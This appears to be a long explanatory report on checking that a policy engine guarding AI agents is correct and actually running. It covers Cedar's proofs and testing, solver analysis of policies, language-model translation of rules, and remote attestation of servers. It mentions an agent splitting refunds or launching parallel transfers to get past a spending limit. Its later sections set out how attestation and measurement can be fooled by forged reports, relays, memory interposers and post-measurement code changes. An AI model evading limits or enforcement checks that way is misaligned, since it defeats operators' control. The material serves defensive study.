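The Rust code is much longer partly because it includes optimizations and helpful error messages. The developers could have built the whole product in Lean and proved the deployed version correct. Lean was fast enough, since its authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds per test, compared with 10 for the Rust one. But few programmers know Lean, and engineers would have had to debug the C code it generates. The developers also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but the available tools didn't support enough of Rust.

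### The parts that are only tested

No proof shows that the Rust engine matches the Lean model. The developers rely on differential testing, in which a program generates random policies, data and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any difference in their results. Purely random inputs would mostly produce errors, so the program first generates a schema, then builds data, policies and requests that fit it. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day, and most sets produce millions of inputs in that time.

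The parser, which turns a policy's text into a form the engine can evaluate, has no Lean model to compare against, so the developers test it in other ways. For example, they convert a random policy to text, parse the text, and check that they get the original policy back.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, and testing exposed 21 in various components. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and the other 11 from testing properties of the Rust code directly. In one case, the Rust engine accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the Lean model didn't. Under the octal convention, 010.0.0.1 means 8.0.0.1, so a rule that trusts addresses from the shop's office could have trusted the wrong computer. The proofs could not have found this bug, because it was in a Rust package that they don't cover.

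One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because the generator was extremely unlikely to produce such inputs. If a fault affects one generated input in a billion, ten million tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Random testing also can't find faults triggered only by inputs the generator never produces. The generator produced only policies with correct syntax, so it missed parser bugs that malformed policies triggered.

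The paper lists nine bugs that testing missed, all since fixed. The most worrying for the shop was a mistake in how the Rust engine evaluated `in`, which checks whether someone belongs to a group. A rule that lets the managers' group approve refunds would depend on that check.

The evidence for Cedar's engine is a proof about the model plus extensive testing of the Rust code against that model. This evidence is much stronger than ordinary testing, because the model supplies a correct answer for every random input. According to AWS, the developers don't release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date. But the shop still has to trust the Rust code on untested inputs, the Rust compiler and the small part of Lean that checks proofs. It also needs separate evidence that its servers run this engine.

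*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a similar approach for AI agents. A procedure with a Lean proof decides whether a tool call is acceptable under a reviewed policy, given trusted facts and the agent's earlier actions. The guarantee holds only if the trusted facts are correct.

### Turning a policy into a formula

The shop can look for mistakes in its policy by translating it into a logical formula and giving that formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The formula can involve numbers, text and sets as well as true and false values.

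Suppose the old rule allows a refund if the amount is at most $500 or a manager has approved it. An engineer rewrites the rule and types "less than" instead of "at most". Let x be the amount in whole dollars, and let v be true if a manager has approved the refund:

Old(x, v) = (x ≤ 500) or v

New(x, v) = (x < 500) or v

The shop asks the solver for a refund that the old rule allows and the new one refuses. The new rule refuses a refund when x is at least 500 and v is false, so the solver looks for values that satisfy:

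((x ≤ 500) or v) and (x ≥ 500) and (not v)

Since v has to be false, the first part requires x to be at most 500. The second requires x to be at least 500. The solver returns the only solution, which is amount = 500, not approved.

The shop can also ask the solver to find a refund that the new rule allows and the old one refuses. Such a refund would have to be unapproved and both below and above $500, so the solver proves that none exists. The shop now knows that the new rule is stricter, and that the only difference is that it refuses an unapproved refund of exactly $500. By comparison, 1,000 random tests with unapproved amounts from $1 to $10,000 would have about a 10% chance of including $500.

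This kind of comparison is most useful when an edit has a surprising effect. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a policy that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This allows more discounts, even though adding a condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets a discount that the old policy denied. Cedar's analysis labels the new policy "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds.

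The solver can also check a policy without comparing it to an older version. It can find a rule that never allows anything, such as one that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, or a permit rule that a forbid rule completely cancels. These checks work because Cedar has no loops and its decisions don't depend on earlier requests. No program can always determine whether two pieces of code in a general-purpose programming language give the same answers.

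### Proving the translation correct

A mistake in translating a policy into a formula could make the solver's answer worthless. For example, if the translator dropped the approval condition from both of the shop's rules, the solver would compare two rules that the shop never wrote. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a translator for Cedar with a proof in Lean. The central theorem is that a policy and its formula give the same result on equivalent inputs.

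The proof also covers translating the solver's answer back into a request that the shop can read. This is hard because a solver can return impossible data, such as a group that contains itself. SymCert repairs the data without changing what the policies decide, and the proof shows that the repair always works. The analyses built on SymCert are therefore both sound and complete. If an analysis reports that a policy denies every request, that is true, and if it returns a counterexample, the policy does allow that request.

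The models and supporting code took 158 person-hours and the proofs 505. The proofs caught subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. Once this groundwork was finished, Torlak modeled and proved five analyses in a single working day. They check whether a policy:

- denies everything
- allows everything
- allows at least everything that another policy allows
- allows exactly the same requests as another policy
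- has no allowed requests in common with another policy

A demonstration tool ran these analyses on eight example Cedar applications. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of the applications.

The guarantee assumes that the solver is correct, which hasn't been proved here. The shop can check a counterexample by running it through the engine, but it has no such easy check when the solver reports that none exists. Also, AWS's production service runs a Rust version of SymCert, which the developers test against the Lean version every day but haven't proved correct.

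SymCert also assumes that every record a request or policy refers to is present. Torlak explains that without this assumption, missing records could violate nearly any interesting property. But a gateway can omit records, as in the earlier example where a missing customer record disables the fraud rule. The live system could therefore pay a customer under fraud review even if the analysis had proved that the policy refuses all such customers.

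AWS has used a similar method for years on the policies that control access to its cloud services. Its tool, Zelkova, answers about a billion queries a day about who can reach which resources. Since July 2024, AWS has also offered customers a check for whether a policy makes a resource public. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it may flag access that the policy doesn't grant. That is a reasonable compromise for a security check if false alarms are rare enough that people keep reading them.

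### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar's decisions don't depend on earlier requests, so Cedar alone can't stop an agent from splitting a large refund into many small ones. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about an agent's past actions. The shop could use it to limit a customer's total refunds over 12 hours.

Such rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can start three $2,000 transfers at once, and all three pass because none has finished. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it stops the third.

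A solver might find this kind of mistake, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on policies with conditions about the past, which is partly why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The shop could keep the simple rules in a set that it can analyze, and separately test the rules about earlier actions with several requests running at once. Alternatively, its own software could calculate the running total and pass it to Cedar as a fact. The solver could then analyze the limit, but the shop would have to check the calculation another way.

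### From ordinary language to policy code

Most people who set refund rules don't write Cedar, so several tools use a language model to translate for them. AWS's AgentCore Policy, the translation service described earlier, became available to all customers in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service uses mathematical analysis to check for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and uses any problems it finds to correct the translation.

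The service also analyzes how a new policy interacts with existing ones. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that the validation mode the customer chooses determines whether a problem blocks the new policy.

These checks would miss the earlier mistake of writing "500 or more" for "over 500", because the faulty policy still allows some refunds, refuses others and contains no contradiction. To find the error, the solver would need to compare the policy with a correct formal version, and the shop has only an English sentence.

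AWS's tool for writing Dogwood policies first splits a document into single rules and sets aside any that the language can't express. Otherwise, a model might turn "act in the customer's best interest" into a valid policy that enforces something else. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows that English rules can also be ambiguous. For instance, a limit of "three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account. The tool returns each policy next to its source sentence, and AWS tells customers to review the policy because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

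Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks similarly translate business policies into formal logic, but they use it to check a language model's output (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026, *Prove It, Part 2*). They could catch the shop's chatbot telling a customer that a $900 refund needs no approval. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the checks store each rule both as a formula and in ordinary language, which makes it easier for a person to compare the two. The checks can cover only what the formal rules express, although Buliani and colleagues advertise "full coverage".

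### How often the translation is right

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested language models on 375 access-control tasks. Each model received the requirements in English and a schema, and had one attempt to write a Cedar policy. A solver then checked whether the policy stayed between two limits:

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

The floor contains the requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling contains every request that it may allow. If the shop wants to require approval only for refunds over $500, a request to refund exactly $500 without approval is in the floor, and a policy that refuses it fails the check.

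GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of the tasks but passed every check in only 34%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 31%. Both passed about 70% of the individual checks, so a typical wrong policy still passed most of its checks. In one of the paper's examples, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, but requests from the company network don't need an approved invoice. If a model writes the network exception as a separate permission without the business-hours limit, managers on the network can also issue payments outside business hours.

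These figures may understate the models' ability. Software produced the checks with help from language models, and where the English was ambiguous, a policy could fail because it was based on a different reasonable reading. Zhou and colleagues also trained a much smaller model that passed every check in 47% of the tasks, but part of what it learned may be how the software interprets ambiguous sentences.

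Specific feedback raised the pass rate of an earlier version of the small model from 43% to 64%. The researchers told it which checks had failed and gave it any counterexamples the solver had found. Telling it only that it had failed added about two percentage points.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built around this kind of feedback. A model first breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a person or another model approves each one. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. The model then writes a policy and tightens or loosens it based on the solver's feedback until the policy passes every check.

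AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases. Without the tool, the same model produced an equivalent policy in 132 cases. The English requirements came from structured descriptions and were clearer than most real documents, so a company's own rules would probably produce more errors.

A high rate of blocked actions is much weaker evidence of a good translation. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records, of which earlier researchers had coded only 23 rules by hand. When they replayed recorded runs of non-malicious tasks, their Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change something. Many of these blocks may have been correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every change,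 but a policy that refused all changes would have blocked all 259. The study set out to measure how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether agents could still do their jobs.

### When a proof covers the wrong rule

A proof can show only that a policy satisfies a written specification. If the specification is wrong, the policy is wrong too, despite a valid proof. This can happen even with a careful process. All 197 of AutoCedar's finished policies passed their own checks, but 19 differed from the reference. The checks were wrong in all 19 cases, and in 16 they required the policy to allow something that the reference denied.

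The usual reply is that people recognize a wrong decision more easily than a wrong formula. An administrator may overlook `>=` in a policy, but would probably notice a report that a $500 refund needs approval. The solver can supply such cases even when there is no older policy for comparison. For example, the shop could use it to find an amount x such that the policy allows an unapproved refund of x dollars but refuses one of x + 1. The answer is 500 for the rule the shop wanted and 499 for the mistranslated one. SymCert's five analyses don't include this problem, but an SMT solver can solve it.

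Some evidence suggests that precise descriptions help people review policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a policy allows. The tool mathematically checks a language model's simplified description and uses an exact one if the simplified version isn't accurate enough. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

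Translating the code back into English could also help. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model restates each rule in English and compares the result with the original sentence. A person then reviews the rules the tool flags. The shop would see "refunds of $500 or more need approval" next to "refunds over $500 need approval" only if the tool flagged the difference, so for a short policy it would be safer for someone to read every pair.

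Counterexamples can't reveal a distinction that the schema leaves out. *AutoCedar* gives the example of a musician who wants to share an album with her band. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", members of every other band can download it too. No later check can detect this, because the data doesn't include which band anyone belongs to.

The shop's schema has a similar gap. It records the amount and whether a manager has approved the refund, but not which refund the manager approved. If the gateway reused an approval from another order, the solver's example would read "amount = 620, approved", and the administrator would see nothing wrong. The shop should therefore review the schema before the rules, and look for pairs of refunds that have the same value in every field but that the shop would treat differently.

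## What do measured boot and remote attestation prove?

The shop can choose a well-tested policy engine, check its policy with a solver, and still run something else on its servers. Hashing a server's files doesn't prove what the server is running, because someone may have altered the hashing program. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and protected hardware keeps the results. In remote attestation, the hardware signs those results so that a customer or regulator can check them from elsewhere.

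### Hashing each program before it runs

A server starts in stages. Its firmware, the software built into the machine, starts the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else, including the policy engine. With measured boot, each stage takes a measurement (a hash) of the next before starting it.

Many computers keep these measurements in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Software can't write a value of its choice into the chip's registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the value already there:

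new register = H(old register || H(component))

The sign || means joining two strings end to end. If the register starts at R₀, a string of zeros, it changes as follows:

R₁ = H(R₀ || H(firmware))

R₂ = H(R₁ || H(kernel))

R₃ = H(R₂ || H(policy engine))

R₃ depends on all three programs and on their order. To see how in a toy version, suppose the hashes of the firmware, kernel and engine are 7, 4 and 9. Instead of applying SHA-256, the chip multiplies the old value by 3, adds the new hash and keeps the last two digits.

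| What the server loads | Register after each measurement |
|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, engine | 7, 25, 84 |
| Firmware, engine, kernel | 7, 30, 94 |
| Firmware, kernel, altered engine (hash 2) | 7, 25, 77 |
| Firmware, kernel, engine, then an unmeasured file | 7, 25, 84 |

Order matters in practice when, for example, an engine loads two settings files and the later one overrides the earlier.

If the shop's server measures the engine but not the policy file, the register holds the same value whether the refund limit is $500 or $5,000.

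An altered program can't easily avoid detection, because its hash is in the register before it runs. In the toy version, the altered engine could submit a made-up measurement of 53, which would bring the register from 77 back to 84. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that produces a chosen register value is infeasible.

Nothing measures the first program in the chain, so everyone who relies on the register has to trust that program. Manufacturers usually put it where other software can't change it.

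Nobody can work backwards from the register to a list of programs, so the server also keeps an ordinary log of its measurements. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the register, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry.

### Recording software or refusing it

Secure boot refuses to start any program that lacks an approved digital signature, while measured boot starts any program but records it.

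Secure boot can stop an intruder from installing a different engine on the shop's server. It gives little protection to a customer who distrusts the shop, because the shop can sign a lax engine with the same key as a strict one. Secure boot also accepts old programs with known flaws unless someone has revoked their approval. Measured boot lets the customer see which version started, but it doesn't prevent a bad version from starting.

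A system can use both signature checks and measurements. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, describes servers that run AI models on people's WhatsApp messages, for example to summarize unread ones. Meta designed the system so that the company can't read the messages. The servers' NVIDIA graphics processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they also measure what they load. Before using a graphics processor, the server's software compares these measurements with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they don't match.

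### Isolating the engine from its operator

Measured boot records which software started, but an operator who controls the operating system could still change the engine in memory afterward. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by using hardware to isolate part of the computer.

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Arca*, distinguish two kinds of hardware protection. Intel's SGX protects a single program, so the operating system around it stays outside the trusted computing base. But the program runs more slowly because it must leave the protected area whenever it needs the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This is faster, but it adds that operating system to the trusted computing base.

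Meta's servers use SEV-SNP, in which the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can't access. The processor also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, so the hypervisor can't swap pages undetected.

When a virtual machine starts, a separate security processor inside the chip hashes its initial memory. The result, called the launch digest, covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small start-up program. The start-up program contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it before continuing. Anyone who replaces the file system must therefore also replace the start-up program, which changes the launch digest.

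The shop could build its server the same way, with the gateway, engine and policy file all inside the file system. Changing the limit from $500 to $5,000 would then change the launch digest.

### A remote attestation exchange

Suppose a regulator wants to check the shop's server from another city. If the shop follows Meta's design, the exchange works like this:

1. The regulator's computer picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
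2. Software inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys for the connection. The private key stays inside.
3. The software gives the security processor hashes that cover the nonce and the public key.
4. The security processor puts these in a report with the launch digest, the firmware version and the virtual machine's security settings. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
5. The regulator's computer checks the signature and the certificates behind it. An AMD signing key vouches for the chip's key, and AMD's root key vouches for the signing key. The regulator already has a copy of the root key.
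6. The regulator's computer checks that the nonce and public key are the right ones, that the firmware is recent enough and the settings are acceptable, and that the launch digest equals the expected value.

A verifier has to check the settings separately because the launch digest doesn't include them. For instance, one setting permits debugging, which lets the hypervisor read the protected memory, and turning it on doesn't change the digest.

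If every check passes, and the chip works correctly and its key is still secret, the regulator knows that a virtual machine with the expected digest started on a genuine AMD chip. The nonce shows that the report is new. But the report covers only one virtual machine, and the shop may be paying refunds from another server that has no TEE.

### What the expected value stands for

A regulator can't interpret a launch digest without knowing which software produces it. The shop could publish its source code, but compiling that code on another computer often gives slightly different bytes, because build tools record dates, folder names and other details. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can read the source, compile it, and calculate the digest that a server running that software should report.

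Without reproducible builds, outsiders have to search the compiled software for hidden changes. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a security audit of Meta's system, explains why this is hard. In one hypothetical case, an engineer changes the start-up code so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. The system still passes all the normal tests, but an attacker needs only about 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts to find a malicious file that gets through, which is easy for one computer. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2^256 attempts.

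Outsiders also need to know that every customer gets the same software. Otherwise, the shop could send a regulator to a strict version and everyone else to a lax one, and declare both digests valid. A public log of approved versions makes this harder, because customers' software accepts a digest only with proof that an outside company has logged it. The shop then can't use the lax version without listing it where researchers can find it.

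A log doesn't stop the shop from using a bad version. Hess and colleagues judged Meta's system by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually. That may be good enough for refunds, since the shop can correct a wrong payment later, but it's a weaker safeguard against actions that nobody can undo.

Cloudflare keeps the log for Meta. Many public logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders check that nobody has altered or removed earlier entries. Meta says its log is simpler and has no Merkle tree, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Hess and colleagues listed this dependence as unresolved. Meta replied that an attacker would need the cooperation of two separate parties.

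Old log entries are another problem. A version that was sound last year may have a known flaw today, but its log entry is still genuine, like an old policy with a valid signature. Meta's log entries originally never expired. Approval for a base virtual machine image now lasts for weeks, and Meta publishes a list of revoked versions every three hours. These dates would be useless if the operator could set the server's clock back. By the October 2026 edition of the white paper, the virtual machine gets the time from an authenticated network source when it starts and then relies on a hardware counter that the hypervisor can't influence.

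Researchers can inspect the software in the log, but Meta keeps its AI models and system prompts private. Outsiders can tell from the log that a prompt has changed, but they can't read the prompt. If the shop treated its refund policy this way, customers could detect a change but couldn't tell whether the policy had become stricter.

The hash in the log also has to cover everything that affects how the system uses the files. Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed the contents of private files in alphabetical order of their names, but left the names out of the hash. Suppose the shop did this with two files, `agent-limit` containing "$500" and `manager-limit` containing "$5,000". It could rename the first to `a-unused` and the second to `agent-limit`. The contents would still be in the same order, so the hash would match, but the agent's limit would now be $5,000. Meta left the issue unresolved,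 replying that its private files contain no code and that its internal controls make such an attack harder. That answer wouldn't help the shop, because changing a number in its policy is enough to do damage.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and the running servers. They found 28 issues and rated eight high severity. Meta fully fixed six of those eight, along with all four medium-severity issues. It left half of the 16 less serious ones unfixed.

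Four of the high-severity issues concern ways for an attestation report to pass every check that WhatsApp made and still mislead.

One involved settings that the virtual machine loaded from its host after the measurement, some of which could make it run extra code. A Meta insider could have edited the settings file to run their own program inside the TEE without changing the launch digest, as in the last row of the toy table. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can't include the slashes needed to write a full file path. The file is still unmeasured, but the virtual machine now treats it as untrusted.

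The launch digest also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, which can contain small programs. A malicious host could have used them to describe a fake device with access to the protected memory. Meta added the hash of the correct tables to the launch digest, and the start-up code now checks the tables against that hash. The October 2026 white paper still lists a check on these tables.

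WhatsApp also trusted the firmware version number in AMD's attestation report. The firmware fills in that number itself, so an attacker who controlled old firmware could make it report the latest version. Each chip has a different signing key for each firmware version, and AMD's certificate for the key names the version. Firmware can't obtain the keys for versions newer than itself, so the certificate is a better check. WhatsApp now checks that the report and the certificate agree and that the version is recent enough.

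Finally, the reports contained no nonce (a random number used only once). Someone who broke into one TEE and copied its connection key could have reused that key and the matching report on an ordinary server, with any number of users. They would not have needed to stay inside the TEE unnoticed, which is usually much harder than breaking in once. Each report now includes a nonce from the user's device.

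WhatsApp's app also accepted approvals from unmonitored test logs, and the servers didn't check the graphics processors' attestations. Meta fixed both problems. It only partly fixed the remaining two high-severity issues: its software images weren't reproducible, and the app accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends negative testing, which means supplying bad inputs to see whether the system rejects them. The shop could do this by changing each file, table and setting that its server receives from the host. After each change, either the server should refuse to start or the regulator's check should fail. If the server starts and the report still passes, the shop has found an input that it neither measures nor checks.

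### Fresh reports from the wrong machine

A nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but the attacker may be able to relay a new one. When a user connects to the attacker's machine, that machine forwards the user's nonce to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's report as its own. The report is fresh and correctly signed, but it describes a different machine from the one receiving the user's data. To prevent this, the system has to tie the report to the encrypted connection.

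Sardar (2026) used ProVerif, a program that analyzes security protocols mathematically, to examine seven ways of performing attestation while the connection is being set up in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*. None prevented relay attacks, which don't require physical access to the machine. Sardar lists Meta as using one of the seven, in which only the user's random number ties the attestation report to the connection.

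Meta's October 2026 white paper describes a stronger design, since the report also covers the connection's public key and the user's device checks it. This may not be enough, because Sardar found that a method combining a nonce with the server's public key also fails. Two other suppliers of TEE software, Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, have published security advisories about the flaw and rated it high severity.

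Trail of Bits recommends that the attestation report cover a value calculated from the messages that set up the connection, and points to a draft internet standard for doing so. The shop should follow that advice if its customers will use attestation to decide where to send confidential data. The risk is different for a regulator who only wants to know which policy a server enforces, because a relayed report would describe a real, compliant server other than the one that answered.

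### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use an interposer, a small device fitted between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the first two worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and that TEE.fail extended WireTap to the newer DDR5.

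*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the deterministic memory encryption chosen for server processors. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, an attacker uses these repetitions to infer secrets. Battering RAM maps several addresses to one place in memory. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted attacks of this type because its encryption changed with every write. Fixing the server chips would require new encryption hardware.

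The theft of a signing key is the worst result for attestation, because the thief can then sign a report containing any measurement, even if the software is running on an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract attestation keys, which an attacker can also use against NVIDIA's protections for graphics processors.

Neither manufacturer offered a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said the research didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

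Attacks on DDR5 memory became more practical in 2026. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact interposer that uses $159 of parts and runs at full speed. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed a valid report containing the false value. An attacker needs physical access once, to install the device, and can do the rest through software.

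Other attacks don't need a visit at all, so the manufacturers can't dismiss them as physical:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Someone with that secret can also derive the keys for newer firmware versions, so a recent version number in a report from one of these chips is no longer good evidence.
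- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP by someone who controls the host's software. It interferes with the security processor's preparations at start-up, so that important memory protections are missing although the processor's own checks pass. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL*, an attack published in November 2026, lets privileged software on AMD machines read data from protected virtual machines. It doesn't change the data, but a stolen private key could let an attacker impersonate the virtual machine.

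A verifier can require newer firmware where that fixes the flaw, and reject chips that firmware can't fix. Hess and colleagues had already advised Meta to use only AMD's Genoa processors or later ones, because researchers had extracted keys from Milan chips by disturbing their power supply. Meta says it will consider switching the service off if a flaw weakens its guarantees and no fix is coming soon. If the shop did the same, people would handle its refunds until the manufacturer released a fix.

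### When the operator holds the machine

Trail of Bits concludes that the WhatsApp faults were "implementation and deployment gaps", not fundamental flaws in the TEE model. The audit supports this for the faults it examined. All four problems with misleading reports arose because Meta's software didn't measure or check something, and Meta could correct them without new hardware. But Trail of Bits didn't attempt physical attacks, and Hess and colleagues warn that SEV-SNP doesn't protect against advanced ones.

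De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that these technologies are supposed to protect data even from the company that runs the servers. They list several people who could install an interposer, including a technician with access to the racks, someone in the supply chain, and an official with legal power to demand access. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centers make installing one harder. Guards are a good defense against outsiders, but they offer little assurance when the operator is under suspicion, because they work for the operator.

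It therefore matters who owns the hardware. If the shop rents a protected virtual machine from a large cloud company, the shop's staff have no physical access to the memory modules, and the cloud company has little reason to risk its business over the shop's refunds. To forge a report, the shop would normally need the cloud company's help or a new flaw that it could exploit from inside its own virtual machine. An AI company with its own data centers doesn't need a partner. It would still have to tamper with its machines and keep the staff involved quiet, so attestation makes cheating harder and more likely to come out, but not infeasible in the way that finding a SHA-256 collision is.

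An attacker can also use a key stolen from one chip to sign reports for a server anywhere, unless the verifier checks which chip the key belongs to. WhatsApp's app didn't check this at the time of the audit, although keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online. Meta now publishes a hash of each approved chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log and watches for unexpected changes to the chips in its servers. Hess and colleagues call this a partial fix, because outsiders can't confirm that the chips on the list are sound.

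They recommend physical safeguards that outsiders could verify. Inspectors would examine new servers, watch their installation, and close the cabinets with numbered seals that show tampering. Each server would hold a certificate key only in temporary memory, and opening the cabinet would cut the power and erase the key. The server would then need a new certificate, which would prompt an investigation. Connection certificates would last about an hour, to limit how long a stolen one could be used.

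These measures would need inspectors who are independent of the operator, since an operator could otherwise reseal its own cabinets. They would cost far too much for a shop's refund desk. They are more realistic for an AI company whose safety claims matter to a government, which could send the inspectors.

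## Can attestation cover what happens after start-up?

Suppose the shop's server hashed its policy engine when it started three weeks ago, and the regulator requests a report from it today. The signature is valid, the nonce is correct, and the measurements match, but the report repeats the hash from three weeks ago. The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report today.

*TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) examines the gap between checking software and relying on that check. A correct report shows which engine the server had loaded when it was measured, even if the report is signed later, but the shop's claim depends on which engine is running when a refund is made. The engine could change in between, as a file can in a Unix file race, except that here the gap can last for weeks.

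A TEE keeps the host from writing to the engine's memory, but software inside the virtual machine still can. A bug in the machine's kernel, or in how the gateway reads a malformed refund request, could let an attacker alter the engine without restarting anything.

### Changing a program after its measurement

Bratus and colleagues wrote a small login program and ran it on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that holds measurements. After the computer loaded and measured the program, they changed a single instruction in the running copy. The program began to accept wrong passwords, but the chip's registers didn't change. The researchers could also restore the original instruction afterward, so a later measurement wouldn't reveal the change.

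The researchers assumed an attacker who had found a flaw in the kernel, and they tried three ways to alter the login program. All three involved the tables the processor uses to find each program's memory. One left the login program's own tables untouched, so a monitor that watched only those tables would have missed it.

The same gap affects secrets that the chip releases only when its registers hold the expected values. If the shop protected its payment key this way, an altered engine could still get the key.

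Bratus and colleagues proposed connecting the chip to the hardware that manages memory. Any operation that could change measured code would cause a trap, interrupting the processor to run a handler that would update the chip. The handler could hash the code again after every change, which would show a verifier what the code had become. Or it could add a random number to the chip's register at the first change, so that the register no longer matched the expected value. The researchers chose the random number because it took less work.

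Changing a processor is expensive, so they built a prototype in which a hypervisor simulated the new hardware. It detected all three attacks and, by their account, slowed the system very little, although programs took longer to start. The shop couldn't use this design on a server where the hypervisor belongs to the party under suspicion. The traps would have to be in the processor or in trusted software inside the TEE.

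The prototype monitored only program code. If the engine keeps its refund limit in memory as data, an attacker could raise it from $500 to $5,000 without causing a trap. Bratus and colleagues suggest letting programmers seal such data once the program has finished writing it. The prototype also didn't detect changes by devices that write to memory directly, or attacks that misuse a program's existing code without altering it.

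### A disk that changes its answer

Measured boot normally ends once the kernel is running. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the process by hashing each program before it runs, and can hash other files too. *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the version of a file that IMA hashes may differ from the version that runs.

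IMA reads the whole file once to hash it. Linux usually keeps the file in memory and runs that copy, but if memory is short, it discards parts of the file and later reads them from the disk again. IMA doesn't hash the file again unless it detects a change, so a malicious disk can supply the genuine file at the first reading and an altered one afterward.

The researchers simulated such a disk on a virtual machine with 512 MiB of memory. The success of the attack depended on how much of the program Linux had to read again:

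| Test program | Conditions | Share altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | Checked its contents immediately | None |
| 64 MiB | Waited while another program claimed 1 MiB | None |
| 64 MiB | Waited while another program claimed 256 MiB | About 64% |
| 768 MiB | Larger than the machine's memory | All but 14 of 201,216 pages |

They also ran a 1 MiB program, cleared Linux's cached copy of it and ran it again. On the second run, the disk altered the entire test area, and IMA did not detect the change.

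Bohling and colleagues acknowledge that IMA's original design didn't try to defend against malicious disks. They argue that it should, because someone could tamper with a disk or its built-in software before delivery or during maintenance. The case is stronger for a rented virtual machine, because the host usually simulates the disk and so wouldn't need to tamper with any hardware if it were dishonest.

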